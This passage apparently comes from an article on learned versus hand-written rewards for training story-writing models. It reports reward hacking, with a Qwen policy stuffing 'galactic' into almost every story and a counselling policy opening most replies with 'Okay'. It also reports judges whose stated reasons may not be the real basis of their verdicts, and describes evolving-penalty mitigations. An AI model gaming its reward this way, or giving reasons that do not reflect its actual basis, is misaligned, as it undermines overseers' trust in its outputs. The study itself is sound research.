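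A controlled experiment ties a similar collapse to a particular reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a reward model from LitBench, a collection of human preferences between stories on Reddit. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward kept rising while the score on an outside writing test fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. The reward model did not score the reasoning that the Qwen model wrote before each story, but repeated patterns appeared there too.

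### Are hand-written rules still needed?

One view is that a good enough reward model makes hand-written scores unnecessary. The comparison with the review classifier and the preferences for RLCS over its untrained version both support this view. Baldo and colleagues also argue against replacing reward models with rubrics, which cover only what their writers thought of.

One objection is that a learned reward also has heuristics, and these are harder to find than those in a formula. The LitBench reward model's bias towards the word "galactic" became visible only when a policy exploited it. Xia and colleagues cite a known bias towards longer answers. They also found that existing judges generally did best on sets where fluency determined the winner, so polished prose with a weak plot may score too well. Outsiders cannot examine CARP's data because licensing prevents its release. CARP's developers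 report that the model often confused extreme violence with humour in early tests.

Written reasons, like those of the RLCS judge, make a verdict easier to check, but they may not be the real basis for it. The judge learned to write them by imitating Gemini, and later training rewarded only the verdict, so an analysis that praises the pacing gets the same reward whether or not pacing affected the choice.

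Developers have used both hand-written and learned rewards. Even Ziegler and colleagues used a hand-written rule alongside their learned reward. A continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens received a fixed reward of −1, which made the samples end like sentences.

Baldo and colleagues had a language model write such rules during training. Every five steps, it read 32 recent drafts with their scores and looked for bad habits in the drafts that training was reinforcing. It could then add one penalty, described in plain language, to a list. A second model checked every new draft against the list, and the reward became

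r = r_learned − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply)

A penalty left the list when none of the sampled drafts triggered it any more.

| Training for stories | Learned reward, late in training | Writing test, best | Writing test, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The policy with penalties earned a lower learned reward than the first policy but did better on the writing test. For two stories with these average rewards, the reward model predicts that people would choose the one from the first policy 78% of the time. The test result contradicts that prediction, but a language model grades the test, and Baldo and colleagues did not ask readers which stories they preferred.

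They also retrained a reward model on the habits they had discovered, but the policy still learned to exploit it. Penalties written during training are also limited, because a habit has to appear before anyone can write a rule against it. In a parallel experiment on counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% without penalties. With penalties, it rose similarly at first and fell only after a rule against that opening was added.
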